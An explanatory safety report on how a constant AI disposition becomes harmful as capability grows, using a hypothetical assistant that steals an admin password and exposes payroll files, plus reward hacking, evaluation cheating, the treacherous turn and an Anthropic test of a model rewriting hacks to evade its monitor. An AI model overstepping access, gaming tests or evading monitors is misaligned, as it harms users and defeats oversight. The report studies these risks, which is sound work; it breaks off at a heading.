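# AI dispositions that become hazardous only as capability rises

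## The claim and the terms it uses

Some tendencies of an AI model do no harm while the model is too weak to act on them effectively, but may do serious harm in a later, more capable model. Possible examples are persistence, flattery and working around obstacles. This matters for safety testing because people may wrongly trust a new generation of models on the basis of the previous generation's clean record.

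### One assistant at two levels of skill

A hypothetical office assistant, built on a language model, prepares reports for a firm's sales team. When something blocks a task, it habitually looks for another way to complete it. A manager asks for last quarter's figures, but the assistant's account cannot access the folder that holds them. The assistant knows very little about computers. It tries the folder again under a different spelling, guesses two passwords, and writes a short program that crashes. It then reports that it could not get the figures, and the manager asks a colleague for them instead.

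Two years later the firm replaces the model with one that has the skills of an expert systems administrator. The request, the locked folder and the habit are the same. The new assistant searches the network, finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file, logs in with it and opens the folder. The manager has the report in four minutes, but the assistant has used a password nobody gave it and copied the payroll file from the same folder to a place where the whole sales team can read it.

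The habit is a *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Many papers call it a "propensity". *Capability* is what a model can bring about when it tries, and it is the only thing that differed between the two assistants. *Opportunity* is the tools, permissions, contacts and time that people give a model, which much of the literature calls "affordances". Both assistants had the same account on the same network. Both made an *attempt* to get round the lock, but only the expert had *success*, meaning it achieved what it was trying to do. If the expert had found a second copy of the figures in a folder open to everyone, it would still have succeeded, but without harming anyone.

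A *hazard* is a state of a system that, together with certain surroundings, leads to harm. The expert assistant is a hazard on a network with a stray password. On a machine with no network, it would have the same disposition but could not reach the payroll file. This example is hypothetical, but several incidents between 2024 and 2026 resemble it.

### Agents, training and tests

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An *agent* is a model inside a program, called a scaffold, that gives it tools (a command line, a browser, an email account) and runs a loop in which the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. An agent with the assistant's habit can therefore take another way in, where a chatbot could only suggest one.

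*Reinforcement learning* is the training method behind much of the recent progress in agents. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the developers of all major general-purpose models were using it to improve reasoning. Often the score depends only on the result, so a model that stops at an obstacle gets nothing, while one that tries a second route sometimes gets full marks. Over thousands of tasks, this training should favour the office assistant's habit, even if no developer intends it.

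Sometimes the designers would have forbidden the second route had they thought of it. Getting a high score that way is *reward hacking*. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early example in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to the people scoring it to be holding the ball. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an OpenAI agent that earned more points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling, crashing and catching fire than it could by finishing the race. Neither system did any damage outside its simulator, because neither could act on anything there.

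*Red-teaming* is the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, usually before release and usually on the developer's behalf. The testers may be people or other programs. They record each failure, and the total is a *red-team tally*. Developers can then argue that a model is safe to release because thousands of attempts to provoke it produced few harmful results. If testers had tried the novice assistant on 1,000 locked folders and counted the private files it exposed, they would have counted zero, and that count would have been accurate. The problem arises when the firm treats the same zero as evidence about the expert because it has the same maker, product name and instructions.

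### The argument in numbered steps

1. A weak model has a certain disposition.
2. Harm from that disposition requires that an attempt succeed.
3. Later models succeed more often when they attempt the same thing.
4. The disposition survives into the later models.
5. Therefore harm can appear that no earlier count of harms contained.

The conclusion is modest because it is only about what can happen, and it applies only to counts of harm. If testers had counted the novice's attempts instead of its results, they would have recorded 1,000 out of 1,000.

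Ngo and colleagues describe a mechanism by which better skills make a bad aim more harmful. An agent that chooses actions by planning might have two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of each action and one that scores them. If the scoring part has a systematic bias and rates some unwanted outcomes too highly, improving the predictions leaves that bias in place and makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that normally help a model cope with new situations may be useless or harmful here. Present language models may not divide so neatly into a predictor and a scorer, so this is an intuition about how premises 3 and 4 can combine, not a proof that they do.

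Premise 4 is the most open to dispute, because developers train each later model on new data and with new penalties, and they may train the habit away. Hadshar's review reported some early evidence in the other direction. In one set of experiments, larger language models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. In another, where researchers had given agents a flawed goal, the more capable agents strayed further from what the designers intended, and the change was sometimes very sudden. Hadshar called these "tentative signs", which seems right, and the models were small by 2026 standards.

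It is also unclear what would count as evidence that a disposition has gone. When developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, the model may lose the tendency to misbehave, or it may learn which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Observed failures would fall in either case, and Ngo and colleagues point out that human supervisors will struggle to tell the two apart.

The first premise is open to doubt because it assumes that testers can recognise a disposition in a model too clumsy to carry it through. One researcher Hadshar interviewed noted that when a language model produces falsehoods, it is a matter of judgment whether the model is exploiting a flawed objective or lacks the ability to do better. A weak model may also not have the disposition at all. Hadshar looked for cases of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges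 from it afterwards. She found few, none of them harmful in themselves, and could not say whether the phenomenon was unimportant or would only arise in more goal-directed systems. If some dispositions arise only with capability, the argument above doesn't cover them, and testers would get no warning from counting the weak model's attempts.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but failed attempts can also do harm. For example, the novice's two wrong passwords might have locked a colleague out of her account. The argument concerns the larger harms that only a competent attempt can cause.

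The claim also assumes something the five steps leave out, that people will keep giving later models at least as much opportunity. A firm could instead respond to a more skilled assistant by removing its network access. Figures from one developer, however, suggest that opportunity is growing. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how its own staff use coding agents, the median researcher's daily usage in October 2026 came to \$2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. Heavier use means more occasions on which an agent meets an obstacle, though it doesn't necessarily mean wider permissions.

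### How fast success has risen

Almost everyone agrees that later models succeed more often, but people disagree about how much more often and at what kind of work. The best-known measure is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and, for most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. The agent's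 chance of success on an individual task near the horizon can be far from 50%. When METR tried GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The newest measurement comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, the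 newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about one work week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 600-fold since GPT-4, though that figure is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way.

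This is close to the right measure for the office assistant. The task suite used for measurements up to mid-2026 consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and finding and using a stray password is that kind of work. The measure is of little use for flattery, where success means pleasing or persuading a person.

The individual values are very uncertain. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. The resulting error was often a factor of two in both directions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Other reasonable choices of curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the horizons for 80% success by up to 100%. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite, and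 the November update added much longer tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite in January, the new values generally fell within the old intervals, which offers some reassurance.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, before its release. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold, though it cautioned that the wording of the prompts can affect the rate. The model's disposition to look for another way therefore affected the measurement of its capability. Counting the cheats as successes overstates the model's skill at the intended task,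 while counting them as failures leaves the skill used in cheating out of the score.

Critics have mostly objected to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and draws on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. None involves other autonomous agents, and very few carry penalties for mistakes. A real network has alarms and administrators, and a wrong move can end an agent's attempt. A time horizon measured on METR's tasks therefore probably overstates how often an agent would succeed against a defended system. The November update included some work that calls for judgment, and models did badly at it. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

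The cognitive scientist Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and does not show that a model is reliable. This is a good objection to using the graph to predict who will lose their job. It has much less force here, because an agent that gets past an access control half the time is unsafe, and repeated attempts make it more likely to get through.

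Data from inside the companies are harder to dismiss. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour. Extrapolations from METR's measure gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations implied. However, premise 3 does not require the faster growth. By OpenAI's own estimates, its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%.

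## When a harmless disposition and a harmful one are the same disposition

Premise 4 is that a disposition carries over from a weak model to a strong one. To check this, testers must be able to tell whether two models of very different skill have the same disposition, and they cannot tell from behaviour alone. Someone who read only the logs of the two office assistants could reasonably say that they have different tendencies, since the novice fumbles and the expert breaks in.

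Philosophers have argued about dispositions since the early twentieth century, mostly using glasses, wires and poisons as examples. Their work is useful here because it requires anyone who ascribes a disposition to state exactly what the thing is disposed to do, and under what conditions.

### What the two assistants are disposed to do

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. It is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. The *simple conditional analysis* defines dispositions this way: x is disposed to do M when C holds if and only if x would do M if C held. C is the stimulus and M is the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Goodman and Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis.

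Suppose a locked folder stands between each assistant and its task. Both the expert and the novice would try another way in, but only the expert would succeed. They therefore share the disposition to try another way in, but only the expert has the disposition to open the folder. We can't use the simple definition to decide whether the two assistants have the same disposition until we specify which behavior we mean.

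Everyday words like "fragile" and "persistent" obscure this choice because they don't specify what triggers a disposition or what behavior results, and one word can cover several dispositions. A fragile glass may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it. An assistant may be called persistent because it retries after an error message, looks for a way round a refused permission, or carries on after a person has told it to stop. But a weak model's retrying after error messages is little evidence that a strong model will ignore orders to stop, and it is a mistake to infer one from the other just because both are called persistence.

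A label can also be mistaken for an explanation. Molière mocked a doctor who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Saying that the expert got round the lock because it has a disposition to get round obstacles explains about as little. The statement becomes useful when testers fix C and M in advance and then predict what an untested model will do.

### Finks, masks and mimics

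The simple definition also fails in some cases where C and M are clear. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device, an "electro-fink", that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the definition wrongly counts it as live already. If the device runs in reverse, it makes a live wire dead when a conductor approaches, and the definition wrongly classifies that wire as dead. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to toughen it by a spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line.

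Something similar can happen when people test language models. Suppose a company passes every conversation about passwords to a separate, more cautious model. Testers who set up locked folders will see no attempts to break in, but the main model still has the habit of breaking in and will act on it wherever the filter misses the subject. Testers can also make the opposite error, because a language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains five stories about assistants that break into folders, the model may continue the series, and the tester will record a tendency that the prompt created.

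A *mask*, by contrast, leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a glass that would survive a blow because of the packing material around it, but would still be just as fragile. Bird's other example is a poison and its antidote. *Teleological Dispositions* (Kroll 2017) says the poison may already be killing someone when the antidote stops it. A login system that rejects stolen passwords would also mask the expert assistant's habit.

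There are also *mimics*, which produce the effect without the disposition. Lewis's example is a man who hates styrofoam and tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish ends up broken, but it is not fragile. A weak model can mimic a bad disposition by accident. If the novice assistant mistypes a path and opens the payroll folder, a tester counting exposed files will record one, even though the assistant wasn't trying to bypass anything. Counts of harm from weak models can therefore overstate a bad disposition as well as understate it.

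Philosophers have not agreed on a repair. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple definition by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is disposed to break when struck without packing. Lewis proposed a longer definition, which handles finks but not masks, according to Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no conditional account yet handles every counterexample. This disagreement matters little here, because the main rival accounts have the same implication for a model that lacks skill.

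### Lack of skill is not a mask

People who say that a present model is "already" dangerous underneath seem to assume that its ignorance hides a dangerous disposition, and that each improvement in skill exposes more of it.

The comparison fails because packing material and antidotes are outside the fragile or poisonous object, while the novice's ignorance is part of the novice. Handfield (2008), in *Unfinkable dispositions*, proposes testing for a disposition under ideal conditions, which he defines as the absence of finks or antidotes outside the object. If the firm put the novice on a network with no alarms and no login limits, the novice would still fail to open the folder. Some philosophers accept finks and masks inside an object, and Choi's denial that they are possible has drawn several replies. But even an internal mask has to block a process that would otherwise have run to its end,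 and the novice, which guesses wrong, has no such process.

Lewis's longer definition is more exact. On his account, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it has some property B of its own such that, if the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. He then considers a glass that has B but would break only if it also had a further property B′, which it lacks. Lewis judges that this glass is not fragile, even though B would be part of the cause of any breaking. He therefore requires B to be the complete cause, as far as the object's own properties go. The novice has the habit of looking for another way, which is B, but lacks an administrator's knowledge of networks, which is B′. So it is not disposed to open locked folders, though it has part of what that disposition requires.

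A chained dog that lunges at visitors, for example, is disposed to bite them, but the chain masks the disposition. A toothless dog that lunges is disposed to attack but not to bite. Removing the chain releases a danger that already existed, whereas giving the toothless dog teeth creates a new danger from its existing habit of attacking.

The weak and strong models are both disposed to attempt the same actions, but only the strong model is disposed to cause harm. This is a weaker claim than saying that the weak model was dangerous all along, but it gives testers something to look for, because the weak model's attempts are in its logs.

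A model can fail without lacking skill. If the novice fails because its scaffold cuts off every program after ten lines, the obstacle is a mask outside the model, and someone can remove it in an afternoon without training anything. An agent can also gain a missing skill just when it needs it, much as Lewis's glass gains B′, a property it needs in order to break, only when it is struck. For example, an agent that doesn't know how to open a locked folder can search the web for instructions when it meets the lock, and then follow them. Testers who switch off the browser will correctly conclude that the agent they tested cannot open the folder, but they will be wrong if they assume the same of the agent the firm uses, which has a browser.

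A harder difficulty is that trying also takes some skill. An assistant cannot try a second route unless it notices that there might be one. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman define dispositions by proportions: x is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the detailed situations in which C holds. This definition allows for degrees, and the attempt rate is a measure of the same kind. The usual objection is that nobody knows how to count or weigh the situations, which matters in practice for AI models. Suppose that a less eager novice, faced with 1,000 locked folders, notices a possible way round in 100 of them, while an expert notices one in 900 of them, and both try every way round they notice. The attempt rate has risen from 10% to 90% of locked folders but has stayed at 100% of noticed opportunities.

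Both figures are correct because they use different choices of C. A firm that wants to know how often its assistant will make an attempt should use the rate per locked folder, which testers can observe directly. The rate per opportunity noticed helps explain why the rate per locked folder rose, but measuring it requires evidence of what the model noticed, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of that. From here on, a disposition counts as constant if the attempt rate stays about the same over the same observable situations. By that standard, the eager novice and the expert in the original example share a disposition, and the less eager novice has a much weaker one.

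Some evidence suggests that testers can measure tendency and skill separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduces benchmarks for four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among models with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance, and adding propensities improved predictions based on capabilities. This is the right kind of measurement for premise 4, but the paper compares models with similar skill and different tendencies, while premise 4 concerns a tendency that stays the same across a large gap in skill.

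### One habit with two possible causes

Two models can attempt the same things in every situation and still work differently inside. Lewis calls the property that causes a disposition's characteristic response its *causal basis*. One glass may be fragile because of its irregular atomic structure, while another object is fragile because its molecules hold together weakly. David Armstrong identified a disposition with its basis, so the two objects would have different properties that are both called fragility. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson identified it with the property of having *some* suitable basis, so both objects share it.

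The second view is enough for calculating harm. If both assistants try another way into 90% of locked folders, the firm faces the same number of attempts whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal for prediction. The novice might try again because the human writing in its training data is full of people who try again, while the expert might do so because reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing tasks. In that case the match is partly a coincidence, and the novice's habit was not a good reason to expect the same habit in the expert.

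Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, loses one basis for its fragility and instantly gains another. The glass breaks, but the breaking does not manifest the fragility it had before. A developer who trains a new model may likewise replace one source of a habit with another. Testers who compare attempt rates before and after training will see no change, and may wrongly conclude that the training did nothing. We need evidence about how training changes dispositions to know how often this happens.

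### How much belongs to the surroundings

Lewis assumes that dispositions are *intrinsic*, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. He supports this with the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very large brother is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but Lewis says the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother, not to Willie.

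Jennifer McKitrick disagrees, and argues that some dispositions depend on surroundings. A key can lose its power to open a front door when someone changes the lock, even though the key hasn't changed. Her other examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. A person weighs less on the Moon without having changed, and a town becomes more vulnerable when its garrison leaves. Defenders of the intrinsic view reply that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps wherever it is. The philosopher Park argues that McKitrick's definition and all six of her examples fail.

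The dispute affects where testers should look. The habit of trying another way is plausibly intrinsic to a trained model, at least in the sense that it is stored in the model's weights and goes with them to any network. The disposition to expose payroll files is much more like the key's power to open a particular door. The same model would expose the files on a network where someone had left a password in a file, but not after an administrator deleted that file. If McKitrick is right, this is a real disposition of the model that comes and goes with the network. On Lewis's view, the model never had it, and it belongs to the model and network together. Either way, testers cannot detect it by testing the model alone.

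AI agents can often call on systems more capable than themselves. A weak model may have permission to use a much stronger one, or a program that scans networks, so its attempts succeed even though its own skill is poor. Whether an agent is capable enough to be dangerous therefore depends on the whole system, and a firm that assesses only the weak model will underestimate the danger.

### Dormant faults, active faults and hazards

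Engineers who build dependable computers have terms for defects that do no harm yet. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as a departure from correct service, an *error* as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* as the cause of an error. A fault is active when it produces an error and otherwise dormant. *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* (Laprie) describes a chain in which a fault is activated and produces an error, which then propagates and produces a failure. A failure in one component may then cause a fault in the next.

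On these definitions, the novice's habit was an active fault, because every locked folder triggered it. It would have been dormant in an assistant that had never encountered a locked folder. Each time the novice tried a password, it began an unauthorised login, but the effects did not propagate because the password was wrong.

Testers need different methods for dormant faults and active but harmless ones. To find a dormant fault, they must guess what triggers it and supply that trigger. An active but harmless fault leaves traces in ordinary use, so testers can find it by reading logs of attempts, provided that someone keeps the logs and considers failed logins worth checking.

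Engineers use the word "hazard" for the last link, between a system and the people it can hurt. This report uses the word in the sense Leveson gives in *Safeware*, which separates the state of the system from its surroundings. A count of accidents mixes the two. An assistant logged in with a stolen password is in a hazardous state even if it opens nothing sensitive that day. A firm may have a clean record because its assistants never reach that state, or because they reach it every week on a network where nothing valuable is exposed. The record is the same in both cases, but in the second, an accident could follow if someone moves the payroll files onto that network.

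### Ariane 5 and Therac-25

In two well-documented accidents, software that had done no harm in an earlier machine caused a disaster in a later one. The accidents differ in how they resemble the hazard claimed for AI models.

On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which works out the rocket's position and movement and used software from Ariane 4. One routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold numbers above 32,767. The value stayed below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity considerably faster, so the value exceeded the limit and the system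 shut down. Its backup ran the same software, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that both units failed together after 36 seconds of normal flight. The routine was doing nothing useful by then, and ran after lift-off only because of an Ariane 4 requirement that Ariane 5 did not share.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The earlier Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas, but it also had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam when the settings were unsafe, regardless of the software. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied more on the computer and, as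 Leveson relates, decided not to duplicate all the existing interlocks. The company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the new machine reused routines from the Therac-20. The reuse came to light only after someone found one of the bugs in the older machine too.

Ariane 5 is a better example than the Therac case of a disposition that becomes hazardous as capability rises. Ariane 5 reused code from Ariane 4 and nobody removed a safeguard, but the new rocket's higher performance turned a harmless defect into one that destroyed it. The Therac software did not become more capable. Its defect became dangerous because the manufacturer removed an interlock, which was a mask in the philosophers' sense, something that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. The equivalent for an AI model is a firm that keeps the same assistant but withdraws the human approval step,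 which changes the assistant's opportunity to cause harm rather than its capability.

The comparison with Ariane is imperfect, though. The fault never produced an error on Ariane 4, so even a perfect log of attempts would have been empty. Also, the rocket improved while the faulty routine did not change, whereas the office assistant itself has the habit and also becomes more capable.

The Therac-20 is closer to the novice assistant than Ariane 4 is as a guide to early warning, because its fault was active and left traces. Leveson and Turner describe a physicist in Chicago whose Therac-20 kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers when new students, who entered data irregularly, began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, he realised that the same error might be responsible. The interlocks had turned what would have been overdoses into a nuisance that was easy to ignore. The software error in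 Ariane 4 could not have given such a warning, but a suitable test could have found it. The Inquiry Board later reproduced the failure in a simulation using Ariane 5's flight conditions.

If a firm introduces a more skilled assistant and drops the approval step in the same month, and harm follows, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. The firm could separate the two effects by running the old assistant without the approval step on a copy of the network. If the old assistant does no damage there, the new skill was necessary for the harm.

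### Four similar stories with different causes

A harmless model's successor can also be harmful because of other causes, which call for different precautions. The boundaries between these causes are blurred in places, so each needs a difficult example as well as a clear one.

The later model may have a *wholly new disposition*. In a clear case, the old model never tried the unwanted action in situations it understood, and the new one does. Deception is harder to classify. A weak model might give whatever answer earns approval, with no grasp of what its users believe. Its successor can represent a user's beliefs, and it hides a failed test so that the user will keep thinking the program works. One could call this the old tendency to earn approval, now with better means, or a new tendency to deceive.

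Both descriptions are true, but a broad enough label, such as "does what training rewarded", makes almost any new harm count as an old disposition, and the claim of continuity can't be proved false. It is reasonable to accept continuity only under a description that testers could have used at the time to count the weak model's attempts. "Reports success when a test has failed" meets this standard if the weak model also did so, even if its false reports were easy to spot. If the weak model reported its failed tests honestly, the stronger model's concealment is new.

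In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system with aims that its developers would reject deliberately behaves well while it is weak, because it foresees that they would otherwise stop it. When it is strong enough to resist them, it acts on those aims. Bostrom also imagines developers who watch accidents decline as systems improve and conclude that smarter systems are safer. The office assistant is much simpler and hides nothing. Its attempts are as frequent when it is weak as when it is strong, whereas in a treacherous turn they go from almost none to many.

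Bostrom's system still has a constant disposition, which is to act against its developers *when it expects to succeed*. Expected success is part of C, so a rise in capability both triggers the action and makes it possible. This makes the following case hard to classify. A developer penalises an agent for wasted steps, and the agent learns to skip methods that usually fail. It does not guess passwords while it is bad at guessing them, but starts once it becomes good at it. It has no hidden aim and no view about its developers, yet its record looks just like that of a treacherous turn. Its motive resembles the office assistant's, but it gives as little warning as Bostrom's system, because a log of the weak agent's attempts would have been empty in either case.

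*Unfamiliar inputs* can make a model fail even though the model hasn't changed. A system trained on daytime photographs may misread a road at night. In principle this is different from the claim, which is about a model that changes while its inputs stay the same. But a more skilled agent can also reach inputs that weaker ones don't. A novice gives up at the third step of a task, while an expert reaches the fortieth, where it finds a file of passwords that no earlier model had seen and tries them. Similarly, Ariane 5's speed produced a number that the old software had never handled. Testers can often resolve such a case by starting the weak model at step forty with the file open. If it also tries the passwords, it already had the disposition and lacked only the opportunity. If it ignores them, either the tendency is new or the weak model didn't understand the file, and asking it what the file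 contains may show which.

In *misuse*, a person supplies the harmful aim. A criminal who asks for a program to steal passwords gets a useless one from a weak model and a working one from a strong model. This fits all five steps of the argument if the disposition is doing what users ask. But the person chose the harm, so different remedies make sense. A company can refuse or report a criminal customer, but that won't stop an assistant from breaking into folders for an honest one.

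The hard example is a manager who writes, "I need those figures by noon and I don't care how you get them." She did not ask the assistant to break into anything and would be appalled if it did, but she did pressure it. Testers can measure the effect of that pressure by giving the same assistant the same task in neutral words. If it tries to get the administrator's password just as often, the disposition does not depend on her impatience. If it tries only when a user sounds desperate, then C has to include the desperation, and tests that use only calm, polite requests will miss the disposition.

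## How rising capability turns a constant disposition into harm

Once testers have settled what counts as a blocked task and what counts as an attempt, they can put the claim into numbers. The harm to expect from a disposition over a given period is the product of four quantities:

*expected harm = opportunities × attempt rate × success probability × severity*

Opportunities are the occasions when the model could try the unwanted action, such as each time it encounters a locked folder during a year. The attempt rate is the share of those occasions when it tries, the success probability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the average harm from a success. In this formula, the disposition affects only the attempt rate, while capability mainly affects the success probability but tends to increase opportunities and severity too.

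At least one developer, Anthropic, divides the problem in a similar way. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the point that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds. Anthropic therefore assesses separately how likely the model is to attempt such actions and how likely the attempts are to get past the company's monitoring and security. It grades each reason for reassurance as weak or moderate and then reaches an overall judgment without multiplying numbers, so the arithmetic below illustrates the reasoning and is not Anthropic's own calculation.

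### Ten steps and 10,000 blocked tasks

Suppose a firm's assistant meets 10,000 blocked tasks in a year and tries a forbidden workaround on 1 in every 1,000, or ten in total. Each workaround has ten steps, such as finding the right server, opening a configuration file and recognising a password in it. The assistant must get all ten steps right to complete a workaround, and each completed workaround does one harm. Suppose also that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next.

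A weak assistant that gets each step right half the time completes the ten-step route with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. At ten attempts a year, the expected number of harms is about 0.01 a year, and the firm has a 99% chance of seeing none. The table shows how these figures change as the assistant gets better at the individual steps.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all ten steps | Expected harms, 1 attempt per 1,000 tasks | Expected harms, 1 attempt per 10,000 tasks |
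| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 9.0 | 0.90 |

From the top row to the bottom, reliability per step nearly doubles and expected harms rise about 926-fold, while the disposition in the third column stays the same.

In the last column, the developer has also cut the attempt rate tenfold. At 99% reliability, expected harms are still 0.9 a year, over 90 times the weak model's original figure. To get back to that figure, the developer would have to cut attempts to about 1 in 926,000 tasks. A new model can therefore attempt harm much less often than the old one and still be much more dangerous.

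On routes of ten steps, the rise in harm levels off. Ten attempts can cause at most ten harms, however skilled the assistant becomes, and going from 95% to 99% reliability per step increases the harm by only about half. On a route of fifty steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about 8% to about 60%. If the most damaging actions take the most steps, as seems likely for anything that people guard carefully, further gains in skill will keep adding harm after the harm from short routes has levelled off.

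### A hundred tries at a small chance

Goal persistence can turn a negligible risk into a real one by raising the chance of success without any gain in skill. Suppose the weak assistant, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success per try, makes 100 independent tries at the same blocked task. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or about 9%. If it is this persistent on each of the ten tasks where it makes any attempt, expected harms come to about 0.93 a year, roughly the same as for the highly skilled assistant that attempts a tenth as often.

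An agent that fails at the fourth step can often retry that step, which is more efficient than starting again from the beginning. If the weak assistant gets up to five tries at each step, it passes each one 97% of the time and completes the route 73% of the time, using fewer than twenty tries on average. With plenty of time, an agent of mediocre skill can therefore do what would otherwise take high skill, as long as it can continue after a failure.

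For this reason, Anthropic treats a model's chance to fail and try again as important. It judged that Mythos Preview might be able to perform all the tasks in the dangerous scenarios it considered, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and "the ability to fail and iterate". Anthropic bases its case for the model's safety largely on the model's limited ability to perform these tasks covertly and reliably without practice.

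One Anthropic test gives some idea of how much retries can help a model evade detection. Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make the monitor less likely to notice. With a single rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack was still detected often enough for Anthropic to rate it a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could write five variants in each of up to ten rounds, and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold. The model and the monitor were the same in both conditions. The test can't separate the effect of more tries from the effect of feedback, and Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. However, an agent that gets error messages from a computer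 system can also retry and gets some feedback.

### The best-aligned model and the higher risk

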